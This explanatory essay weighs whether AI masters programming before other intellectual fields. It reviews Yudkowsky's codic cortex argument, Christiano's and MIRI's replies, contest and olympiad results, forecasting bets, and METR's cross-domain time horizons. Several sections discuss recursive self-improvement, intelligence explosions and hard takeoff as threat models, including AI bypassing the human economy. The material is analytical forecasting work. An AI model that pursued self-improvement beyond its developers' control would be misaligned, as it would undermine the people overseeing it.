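# Does AI reach human level in programming before other fields, or at about the same time?

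## The claim that AI would master programming first, and the case against it

AI systems reach human level at different kinds of intellectual work at different times. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no computer could hold an ordinary conversation. Researchers who forecast AI pay special attention to where programming falls in this order, because AI systems are software. A system that programmed better than its makers could help build its successor, and the successor could do the same with more skill.

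The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine might surpass people at intellectual activities, including designing machines. Such a machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses Good's passage using the usual modern term, recursive self-improvement, which it applies to cases ranging from humans still doing almost all the work of improving AI to AI doing most of it.

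Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at everything. A machine that surpassed them only at programming could speed up AI research while hospitals, courts and factories ran much as before, and governments would see little in ordinary life to warn them. If AI reached human level in most fields at about the same time, the economy would be changing fast before AI took over the work of improving AI, and many people would already have reason to pay attention.

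The Coding-first view is that AI will be far better than humans at programming well before it matches them in most other intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the best-known argument for it between 2000 and 2002. The Same-time view is that AI will reach human level in programming at roughly the same time as in other intellectual work. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), argued for it in 2022.

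Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about slightly different activities. Yudkowsky's claim concerned programming, which in the narrow sense means writing code to a specification. Christiano's remark about timing concerned software engineering, which means building and maintaining whole systems, often for years and under changing requirements. His numbers concerned AI research, which means improving AI systems. That takes ideas, experiments and judgement about which results to believe, as well as code. An AI could be far ahead of people at writing code to a specification and still behind them at research, so a result about one does not settle the question for the other.

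### Yudkowsky's argument: a sense for code

The argument starts from evolution. People recognise a face without deliberate reasoning because natural selection built machinery for seeing. Early humans had no use for reading or writing code, so programmers have to rely on general reasoning. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) compared the human programmer to a blind painter, and then to an even worse-off painter who has no visual cortex and sets down a picture one pixel at a time. He saw the fragility of ordinary software as a symptom of this handicap.

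Two years earlier, in a mailing list post titled *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) had described the organ that he thought programmers lack. A codic cortex "sees code", he wrote, but doesn't write it. He meant the analogy with the visual cortex to be exact. The visual cortex picks out a knife's edge from the contrast between neighbouring points of light. It does not decide what to do with the knife, and thoughts about sharpness and its uses come afterwards. A codic cortex would likewise pick out small features of code first and then larger ones, up to qualities as abstract as modularity, the degree to which a program divides into separable parts.

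His example was a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human reads it line by line, works out what each line should do, and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. If the argument contains a mistake, the program needs debugging. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track of the actual lines and reasons from an idea of what they are supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, along with its higher-level features. It would notice a missing check for a null pointer (a reference that points to nothing) as directly as people see an edge. He also suggested building this perception by running each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, which would give the system a statistical picture of what the line does.

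He did not think Deep Blue, the IBM computer that won the 1997 chess match, had a chess cortex, because it searched through positions without noticing patterns that recur across the search. Nor did he think Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost to it, had one. Kasparov had a visual cortex and very strong concepts about what he saw on the board. Compilers and spreadsheets did not qualify either. In his account, a sense can do nothing by itself and belongs inside a larger mind that forms concepts from it. A tool that produced code without such a mind would therefore not have been what he was predicting.

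Yudkowsky made the forecast in the 2002 paper. He reasoned that if programmers learned how sensory systems work in general, they could give an AI a sensory system for code, covering everything from a simple teaching language to the machine code of its own hardware. Such an AI, he wrote, "may not need to wait for human-equivalent general intelligence" before it beat a human at programming. He added that computer programs already run long sequences of simple steps much faster than neurons can, and that they do not get bored. Compilers have taken over most low-level optimisation from humans partly because they can optimise stretches of code that nobody would bother to polish by hand. A capable AI might apply the same persistence to higher levels of design.

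The paper is more cautious about this than its later reputation suggests. Yudkowsky wrote "may", and he expected human programmers to do most of the early work of improving such a system. He also described recursive self-improvement as a result of having built a capable AI, not an easy way to build one. But he thought an early lead in programming would matter more than an early lead in, say, chess. He pictured a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, and thought a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest of the surface.

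All of this assumes what Yudkowsky called seed AI, a system that its designers build to understand and modify itself. The designers would know what its parts did, and could add a part for code as deliberately as an engineer adds a camera to a robot. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, later reconstructed the reasoning. By their account, nothing in AI worked very well in 2003, so progress seemed to require an understanding of intelligence, and anyone who had it could build a small, clean system and let it take over the work of improving itself. They add that this did not have to mean writing every rule by hand.

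Deep learning developers instead train a very large network on a great deal of data, without building a codic cortex into it. The network gains abilities whose inner workings the developers mostly do not understand.

People disagree about how seriously MIRI meant the older picture. In the post, Soares and Bensinger grant that seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess at the time, but say that MIRI talked about self-improvement mainly to answer people who thought AI could never go far beyond humans. A later reviewer of the post objected that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, intended to build a seed AI. The 2002 paper supports the reviewer, at least in part, because its stage-by-stage account of how such a system would come to understand and rewrite its own code looks like an engineering plan and not only a debating point.

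### Early objections

Yudkowsky's critics had no code-writing AI to examine, so they attacked the idea of a special organ for programming. *Singularity and the codic cortex*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with future technologies, claims that programming is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could do it properly only if it could do everything else that human intelligence does. A programmer has to understand whatever the program is about, such as payroll or the weather, and invent concepts for representing it. If so, an organ much better at programming than the whole mind is at everything else is unlikely.

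The essay supports this with the history of automatic programming, a subfield of AI that lasted until the early 1980s. It aimed to have computers write working programs from the same specifications a human developer would get. A researcher who wrote his doctorate on the last such project, at Stanford, blamed the failure on language, because nobody could build the part that read the specifications without solving the general problem of AI.

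The Foresight Institute writer conceded that computers would beat people at the bookkeeping side of programming, as they do at adding columns of figures, but saw no reason for the advantage to extend to the conceptual side. The writer also doubted that humans are as badly off as the painter comparison implies, because a few lines of a modern language now do what once took a box of punched cards. Finally, the writer argued that an AI with average human ability would be no use for improving itself, because the average human knows nothing about how an AI works. To be useful, it would have to outdo a whole sector of specialists, each with a career in one of the thousands of techniques involved.

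A writer sympathetic to the claim ran into a related difficulty in *Sensory modality for code*, which tries to describe the new sense by analogy with the vision system of a football-playing robot. That system finds patches of colour, groups them into robots and a ball, converts them into positions on the field and discards everything else. The equivalent for code might be to replace a group of lines with a box labelled with what the lines do, then to group the boxes and label those groups. The writer got stuck on the labels, which have to leave out the code's form but describe its function well enough that the AI could in principle rewrite the program from the labels alone. Working out what a piece of code is for is a large part of what makes programming hard, and under this proposal the new sense would have to do all of that work. This lends support to the AI-complete objection, though the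 attempt is unfinished and so proves little.

Another early commenter thought the comparison with painting failed because painting with a brush is also an acquired skill, and most people with a working visual cortex paint badly.

### Christiano's comment of 2022

The post by Soares and Bensinger appeared on the forum LessWrong in June 2022. By then, language models, which developers train to predict text, had begun to write short pieces of working code, and programmers were using them through tools such as GitHub Copilot. Christiano replied to the post in a long comment.

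He began by saying that improving AI is one human activity among others. If AI were about as good as humans at things in general, it would become superhuman at this activity at roughly the same time as at others. Anyone who expects AI to be unusually good at AI research therefore needs to give a reason.

He guessed that AI would be superhuman at between 15 and 60 percent of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research. He called this a made-up 50 percent confidence interval, meaning that he gave even odds that the true share lay outside it. The middle of the range is a little under 40 percent, which puts AI research somewhat earlier than the typical task.

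AI research would also be automated gradually. Machines would take over some parts of a project while people still added value in others, so research would speed up over a period of years. By then, AI would be doing remarkable things in other fields, and AI research would be a very important part of the economy. Companies could share or copy the improvements that AI made, as they do with ordinary research.

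Christiano contrasted this with a model he found in Yudkowsky's writing, in which growth depends on k, the number of further improvements an AI can find and make after improving itself once. The process dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially, like a nuclear chain reaction, if k is above 1. Christiano thought this model was too simple to be useful, because even a very weak system can have k above 1 given enough time. In his view, the question is how long each round of improvement takes, and the existing pace of AI progress gives some evidence about that.

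He then wrote that, on the record so far, software-engineering AI seemed to behave much like AI in other domains and looked set to cross human level "around broadly the same time rather than much earlier". His main source for the contrary view was the codic cortex, which he said did not fit the modern world well. The systems that write code learn to do so in styles and with tools similar to those of humans, and have no new form of perception. He expected AI that improves AI to work in the same way, perhaps rather clumsily, by trying many things in small steps and relying on human examples and oversight. He made several forecasts, including one about how much AI would be earning in other fields by the time it doubled the pace of AI research, and invited Soares and Yudkowsky to make conflicting ones for the next five years.

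His point about how code models learn is the strongest part of the comment, because it removes the premise Yudkowsky's forecast depended on. A language model takes in a long stretch of text at once, where a human reads line by line. This may be something like the codic cortex, but it works for contracts and medical notes as well as for code, so it gives code no special advantage.

The comment is weaker evidence against the Coding-first view itself. AI could still master programming first for some other reason, such as that computers can easily test code. The claim about timing was also an extrapolation. By Christiano's own description, the code models of 2022 wrote mediocre code, and nobody could yet see when they would reach the level of a working engineer.

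### Soares's reply and the argument from thresholds

Soares did not defend the Coding-first view. He answered that his expectations did not depend on recursive self-improvement. He drew his model from evolution, in which natural selection, a dull process, pushed humans past some threshold that chimpanzees did not cross, and a different process then drove a great deal of further improvement. He expected more shocks of that sort.

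An AI might reach this threshold before or after the one at which it can improve itself. Self-improvement could come first in an AI with a clean design, but Soares thought it might not in the huge opaque networks that developers now build, because it is harder to get started in them. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had confused the two thresholds. Soares and Bensinger had already raised the possibility that a sufficiently tangled AI would master nanotechnology before it could understand its own mind. That would put another science ahead of AI research, reversing the Coding-first order.

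Christiano then asked why anyone should expect thresholds at all. A further reply, from Soares's side of the argument, gave several reasons. Science often has moments when many things start to make sense at once, and starting a new field is a step from nothing to something. The main reason, though, came from human history. People did not evolve separate mental organs for astrophysics, biochemistry and economics. None of these fields existed while the brain was evolving, yet the same brain does all of them. The sciences also appeared within a few decades or centuries of each other. So whoever builds an AI that can really do one science will probably have the machinery for the others, and AI will become capable in many fields at about the same time.

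MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an April 2023 essay, makes the same case for what it calls STEM-level AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that can do the work of the hard sciences. It also quotes Soares saying in 2021 that, in his model, "Actually Good" computer programming is very close to full AGI. If so, AI would become good at programming at about the same time as it became good at everything else.

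This is a second version of the Same-time view, but MIRI agreed with Christiano on very little else. Christiano expected long, fairly smooth trends in each field, which anyone could extrapolate. MIRI expected those trends to be of little use in predicting when the common machinery would fall into place. Several fields reaching human level together would fit both views, but progress in the years before might help decide between them. Steady gains would favour Christiano's view, and a jump in many sciences at once would favour MIRI's. The analogy with humans is also weaker than it looks. Evolution never trained anybody in astrophysics, but developers train language models on the written record of every science, so a model can be strong in one field and weak in another simply because of its training data.

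Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano wrote that AI will develop new network designs slightly faster than people do before it develops them radically faster. The participant he was answering disagreed, arguing that language models' average accuracy in predicting text improves smoothly but particular abilities can appear abruptly. A model might therefore go from no useful research ideas to five with no stage in between.

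### What "the same time" can mean

Taken literally, "at about the same time" means that AI passes a human standard in programming in the same year as it passes the corresponding standard in law or biology. The answer then depends on which standard is used. Most adults cannot program at all, so a system overtakes the average person in programming very early and the best programmers perhaps much later. A fair comparison uses the same level of skill in each field, such as working programmers and working lawyers, or the best people in each. Researchers mostly make these comparisons with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with one another and sometimes with people.

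"The same time" can also refer to the rate of improvement. Two fields may improve equally fast while one stays a year behind the other, so comparing only their rates would miss the lag. A common yardstick for rates is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon especially suits agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. If it doubles every few months in two fields, they are improving at a similar rate, but this doesn't show whether either has reached the level of a professional.

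AI's effect on the world is a third measure, and it may not match either the dates or the rates. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in a written exchange with Yudkowsky that at any point humans will be doing whatever AI cannot, so its impact should have few sharp thresholds. Yudkowsky replied that his own model included something similar, as a reason to expect little effect on economic output until AI is powerful enough to bypass the human economy altogether. Human work of this kind could also hide a lead in programming. If AI writes the code but people still have to decide what to build and whether it works, a software company might produce little more than before, even if the AI is far better at programming than its engineers.

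## Programming contests and mathematics, from school olympiads to open problems

Contests allow programming and mathematics to be judged by the same standard. Each field has a yearly olympiad for school students, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for programming and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for mathematics, and both give gold medals to about one contestant in twelve. The contestants are among the best students in their countries, so winning gold takes far more skill than an average person has. A gold medal doesn't correspond to the level of a working professional, because professionals do different work.

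### AlphaCode and the median contestant

AI first ranked in the middle of a group of human programmers in February 2022, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaCode. DeepMind tested it on Codeforces, a website that runs weekly programming contests. Entrants typically get about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem is a page of English with a story, a description of the input and output, and a few worked examples. A server runs every submitted program on hidden tests.

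In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe training AlphaCode's language model on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on past contest problems with solutions labelled correct or incorrect. For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million candidate programs, half in Python and half in C++. To vary the candidates, the researchers added random topic tags and difficulty ratings to the problem statement.

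AlphaCode then ran the candidates on the worked examples, which eliminated about 99 percent of them. Thousands could still remain, but the researchers allowed only ten submissions per problem. A second model therefore generated more test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. This worked because correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while errors vary widely.

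Writing more candidate programs helped, but each additional one helped less. Without the grouping step, the largest model solved 17 percent of a set of held-out problems with a thousand candidates per problem and 32 percent with a million.

The researchers simulated entering AlphaCode in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 entrants. On average, 54.3 percent of entrants did better than AlphaCode, with a range of 21 to 74 percent across the contests. Codeforces penalises slow answers, so the ranking depended on how fast the researchers assumed AlphaCode would be. The average was 48.4 percent under the most favourable assumption and 77.2 percent under the least favourable.

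Li and colleagues also estimated a Codeforces rating of 1,238, which would put AlphaCode above 72 percent of recently active users. They suggest the two figures differ because stronger programmers enter more contests. Una_Shem, posting on Codeforces, put the rating at about 1,300. DeepMind (2022) described AlphaCode as performing at about the level of the median competitor, which is fair if "competitor" means someone who chooses to enter programming contests.

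Some press reports called AlphaCode as good as an average human programmer. Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, pointed out that DeepMind had not claimed this. The programs impressed him, but he had two objections to the method. First, AlphaCode depended on the worked examples. He estimated that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without them, while human contestants would usually manage. Second, he argued that the number of candidate programs needed might grow exponentially with program length, so if 20 lines took a million candidates, 200 lines might take 10⁶⁰.

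The computer scientist Scott Aaronson relayed a colleague's similar worry about exponential growth. But in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, he thought the critics were missing the main point, that the dog could talk at all. There was also little independent evidence. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) noted that only DeepMind had supplied figures on AlphaCode's performance.

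Davis's arithmetic did not hold for later systems, which solved far harder problems than AlphaCode could. His point about worked examples applies better to them, because the best contest systems still gain a lot from testing programs to see which fail.

### From the middle of the field to first place

AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023. Google reported that it solved 43 percent of the contest problems, compared with 25 percent for the original AlphaCode, and would on average have beaten 85 percent of entrants (quoted by the Codeforces user ratherSimple1, 2023, in *New google competitive programming model seems to have a potential rating*).

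Progress sped up with reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system narrowly missed a bronze medal at the 2024 IOI, placing in the 49th percentile. A year later, another OpenAI system reached gold level, behind only five of the 330 human contestants.

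At the September 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems and the best human team solved eleven. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold level. OpenAI said it had not trained its systems specially for these contests, and at the ICPC it used a group of general reasoning models.

Professional-level contest programmers stayed ahead of AI a little longer. At the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, Przemysław Dębiak (known as Psyho) finished first in the heuristic division, ahead of an OpenAI model in second. Contestants in that division spend hours improving a solution to an open-ended problem. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not good enough in 2025 for the algorithm division,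 which asks for exact solutions to mathematically hard problems.

OpenAI won both divisions in 2026, even though the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour humans. In the algorithm division, its system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, and the runner-up scored 4,300. OpenAI sponsored the event, but its system and the humans faced the same problems. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, told viewers that the company's systems could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

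An AI system reportedly outscored every human contestant on the August 2026 IOI. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a system built on Nemotron, a family of models from the chip company Nvidia, scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Gold required 361.12. People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms the top human score, 498.27 by Xu Qiwen of China, but the AI system's score comes from its developers. Unlike OpenAI, they built their system specifically for this contest.

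Placings at named contests are better evidence than the Codeforces ratings that often accompany new models. *When Elo Lies* (2026) found that average scores on identical contests could differ by 349 points between runs. In a single contest, two runs of DeepSeek v3.1 differed by 1,348 points, more than AlphaCode's rating.

### The mathematical olympiad

AI started further behind in mathematics than in programming. In early 2022 OpenAI had a theorem prover that solved two IMO problems and many from easier American contests. But someone first had to write each problem in a formal language, while AlphaCode worked from ordinary English. Aaronson called this difference crucial in the comments on his post.

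By July 2024, Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard at the IMO, although people still translated the problems and the system took up to three days on some. In July 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores with models that read the problems in English and kept to the contestants' time limits. Each model solved five of the six problems. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

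Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يحقق العلامة الكاملة لأول مرة في أصعب مسابقة رياضيات عالمية* (2026) then reported in July 2026 that AI had achieved a perfect IMO score, 42 out of 42, for the first time. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, so AI matched the best students but could not have beaten them, because 42 is the maximum. Marking matters more at the IMO than at the IOI, since a person has to read each proof and decide whether a gap deserves a lost point. A perfect score from the olympiad's coordinators would therefore be more credible than one from markers a laboratory chose.

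### Christiano and Yudkowsky's wager

In early 2022, after a written exchange the previous November, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky in the post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the IMO, under its time controls, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a less than 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. Christiano also gave a less than 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in any of those years.

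They staked reputation, not money. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 percent and measured the difference in bits, where one bit means that one person gave the outcome twice the probability the other did. A gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit, since his 16 percent was twice Christiano's 8 percent. If no gold came, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent.

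Yudkowsky won. It was somewhat unclear whether the deadline was the 2025 olympiad or the end of that year. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market, records that Christiano preferred to count only an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem did better, because the 2025 systems failed on the sixth question. A perfect score in 2026 would mean that AI solved the hardest problem one year after his deadline.

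Neither man predicted the mathematics result well, since both thought a gold medal much less likely than not. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but one event can't establish who understands AI better. Christiano said beforehand that the wager mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was almost no trend to extrapolate. But he also wrote that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30 to 50 percent.

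The wager was about how soon AI would master olympiad mathematics, not which field it would master first. But Christiano underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and correcting his forecast narrows the expected gap between mathematics and programming. A former olympiad medallist who commented on his post had already connected the two fields, citing AlphaCode's progress as a reason to give better than even odds that AI would solve the easier combinatorics problems by 2024.

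### From olympiad problems to research

Olympiad problems need cleverness but only school mathematics. The best-known benchmark for research-level problems is FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4, its hardest part, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent of 50 problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on this version of Tier 4 in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

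The corrections explain only a little of the rise. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and nobody could have scored on them, a score of 5 percent on the full set would have been about 9 percent on the sound problems, still far below 97.6 percent.

FrontierMath problems have answers that their authors already know. Open problems are a harder test, and AI's record on them depends heavily on who picks the problems. Epoch AI has a set of 68 problems from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left for others to answer. AI solved 2 of them in a run with a fixed budget.

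OpenAI's claims are much larger. In September 2026 it announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's account that an unreleased model found the solution in about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took 17 more. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), they also said OpenAI had used about $15 million worth of computing power. OpenAI denied the allegations.

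On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from its unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, roughly 9 percent of the problems led to a published result. OpenAI estimated that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, its high-end subscription service.

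OpenAI began withdrawing manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Mint, the cause was a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

The checking was still far from complete at the end of November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and decide whether the result matters.

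Readers must work through the text for the remaining results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI garbage. A senior colleague of the mathematician who wrote the Information Age article found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but could not understand the paper about it. Others were enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said the release marked a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

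Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Some of the solved problems were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. If so, even the 9 percent figure is weak evidence of how the model would do on questions that mathematicians bring to it.

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve certain problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The hypothesis is a mathematical claim about the limits of programs, so it belongs partly to computer science. For *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the Standard interviewed the hypothesis's two originators and a prominent sceptic, who were helping to organise an independent review. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the originators, expected AI to take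 over much or most of the solving, leaving humans to verify and explain, at least until the following year.

### The dates side by side

The table includes only results on a contest's problems from the year of the contest. It leaves out later attempts, since the problems might by then have been in a model's training data.

| Standard | Programming | Mathematics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a contest field | February 2022, just below the median on Codeforces | By July 2024, at the IMO | 29 months, programming first, against a weaker field |
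| Any olympiad medal | August 2025, after a near miss in September 2024 | July 2024, silver level, with translated problems and extra time | 13 months, mathematics first |
| Olympiad gold | August 2025 | July 2025 | 1 month, mathematics first |
| Level with or above the best olympiad contestant | August 2026 | July 2026, reported perfect score | 1 month, mathematics first |
| Above the best human team at the ICPC | September 2025 | No counterpart | None to compute |
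| Research problems with known answers | No counterpart | September 2026, FrontierMath Tier 4 | None to compute |
| Open research problems | No counterpart | October 2026, checking unfinished | None to compute |

The one-month gaps are imprecise because both olympiads happen once a year, with the IMO a few weeks before the IOI. A system that became good enough in October 2024 could not have shown it at either until the following summer. The dates therefore support a lag of less than about a year in either direction at gold level. The 29-month lead in the first row also overstates programming's lead, because anyone can enter a Codeforces contest, while only national teams go to the IMO. Against olympiad contestants in 2024, AI did better in mathematics than in programming, though the conditions in mathematics were easier.

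This counts against the Coding-first view in mathematics, but mathematics is about as close to programming as any field. Both reward long chains of exact reasoning, and laboratories use the same general models for both. AI could reach human level in both at about the same time while lagging far behind in medicine or law.

### Why contests flatter AI

Contest problems are short and state everything a solver needs, and there is no existing program to understand first. Aaronson was enthusiastic about AlphaCode, but he agreed with a reader that much of a working developer's job is finding out what the customer needs, and he expected that part to be harder to automate.

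Models can also learn from a great many old contest problems. The Nemotron developers trained a small model on 22,000 of them, which raised its score on the 2025 IOI problems from 130 to 291. They then let it write many solutions, evaluate them and use the feedback to improve them, and the score rose to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. More than half of the improvement came from this loop, which works well because a computer can test a program in seconds. Mathematical proofs are harder to check, although Lean is making it easier to check them by computer.

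Contest time limits also favor AI, because a machine can explore many approaches at once, while a human who fails in three hours might succeed in a week. Psyho guessed that the human finalists in AtCoder's 2026 heuristic division would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. A difference of a few days can decide a contest, but it would matter much less in a year-long software project.

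## METR's comparison of time horizons across task domains

Comparing fields by the length of task that AI can complete reflects ordinary work better than comparing medals does. METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in March 2025. It found that the horizon on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but it had not tested other kinds of work.

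In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), Thomas Kwa, who had worked on that measurement, and Vincent Cheng extended it to other fields. If AI had been far better at programming than at other intellectual work, the time horizon for software should have been much longer than the others.

### The benchmarks and their human times

Kwa and Cheng chose nine existing benchmarks that had public AI scores and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. They ran almost no new tests. Their appendix describes eleven sources of data, including METR's own tasks.

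| Source | What the AI does | Where the human times come from |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | 170 software and research tasks | Timed professionals for most tasks, estimates for about 24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software projects | Estimates, collected by OpenAI, for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves contest-style programming problems | Kwa's usual times when preparing for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
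| MATH | Solves contest mathematics problems | Kwa's own times on 28 sample questions, 24 of which he got right |
| Mock AIME | Solves problems like those in a US olympiad qualifier | An estimate of how a contestant would divide 180 minutes among 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers advanced science questions | The mean of two expert times supplied with each question |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer from images of the screen | Length of human demonstrations |
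| WebArena | Carries out tasks on websites | Public recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Answers questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Drives a car until the driver has to take over | Distance, converted at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |
| RLBench | Controls a robot in 18 tasks | Length of the demonstrations |

For OSWorld, MATH and Mock AIME, METR lengthened the human completion times to account for people who fail. About 72 percent of people succeed on OSWorld, so a two-minute task counts as 2.8 minutes, the expected total time if people try one after another until somebody succeeds. METR did not adjust the times for its own tasks, because many people failed them for reasons that do not apply to AI, such as not really trying. Kwa and Cheng acknowledge that this may make the horizons on METR's tasks too short relative to the others. That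 bias would make any lead in software look smaller than it is.

### How a test score becomes a horizon

METR describes each AI system with two numbers. One is the horizon, h. The other is a slope, β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a task takes a human t minutes, the system's chance of completing it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

If the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the inner bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. The average slope on METR's own tasks was about 0.6. For a system with that slope and a horizon of 100 minutes, a 400-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon. Multiplying 0.6 by 2 gives 1.2, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23 percent.

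On a multiple-choice test, the system can also guess. If c is the chance of guessing correctly, its chance of success becomes c + (1 − c) × p, which is 42 percent for the 400-minute task with four options. The curve also gives horizons for higher success rates. The system would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes, a fifth of its 50 percent horizon.

Some benchmarks publish scores for single tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, and for these METR found the h and β that best fit the scores. Others publish only one overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both, so METR assumed a β of 0.6 and searched for the h that would reproduce the percentage. When Kwa and Cheng tried this shortcut on METR's own tasks, the resulting horizons were within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25 percent.

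METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models tested on it had a slope (β) below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only 28 percent, and METR judged this link between length and difficulty too weak for a time horizon to mean much.

Self-driving needed another method, so Kwa and Cheng used the average distance between disengagements, when a human driver takes over, and assumed that the car is equally likely to fail in any minute. Under this assumption, the car has a 50% chance of failing within ln 2 (about 0.69) times its average time between failures. A car that needs help every 100 minutes on average therefore has a horizon of 69 minutes.

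### What METR found in 2025

METR found that the best models of spring 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, science questions and contest mathematics, and that these horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's own software suite was in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. On Mock AIME, a contest mathematics benchmark, the horizon doubled about every three months.

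Visual computer use had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate. Epoch AI noted that people complete about 73 percent of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best system at the time scored a little over 40 percent. OSWorld's creators attributed many of the failures to trouble controlling the mouse. Over 75 percent of the 550 failed attempts they sampled involved clicks in the wrong place, often after the agent had planned the right steps. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a page as text, so misplaced clicks may not fully explain the failures.

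Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months. Tesla is a questionable choice, because the best system in a field determines when AI reaches human level there. A commenter on *Cross-domain time horizon*, Kwa's preliminary version of the study, complained that Waymo's figures would be more relevant. Kwa also wanted them, but Waymo did not publish disengagement data.

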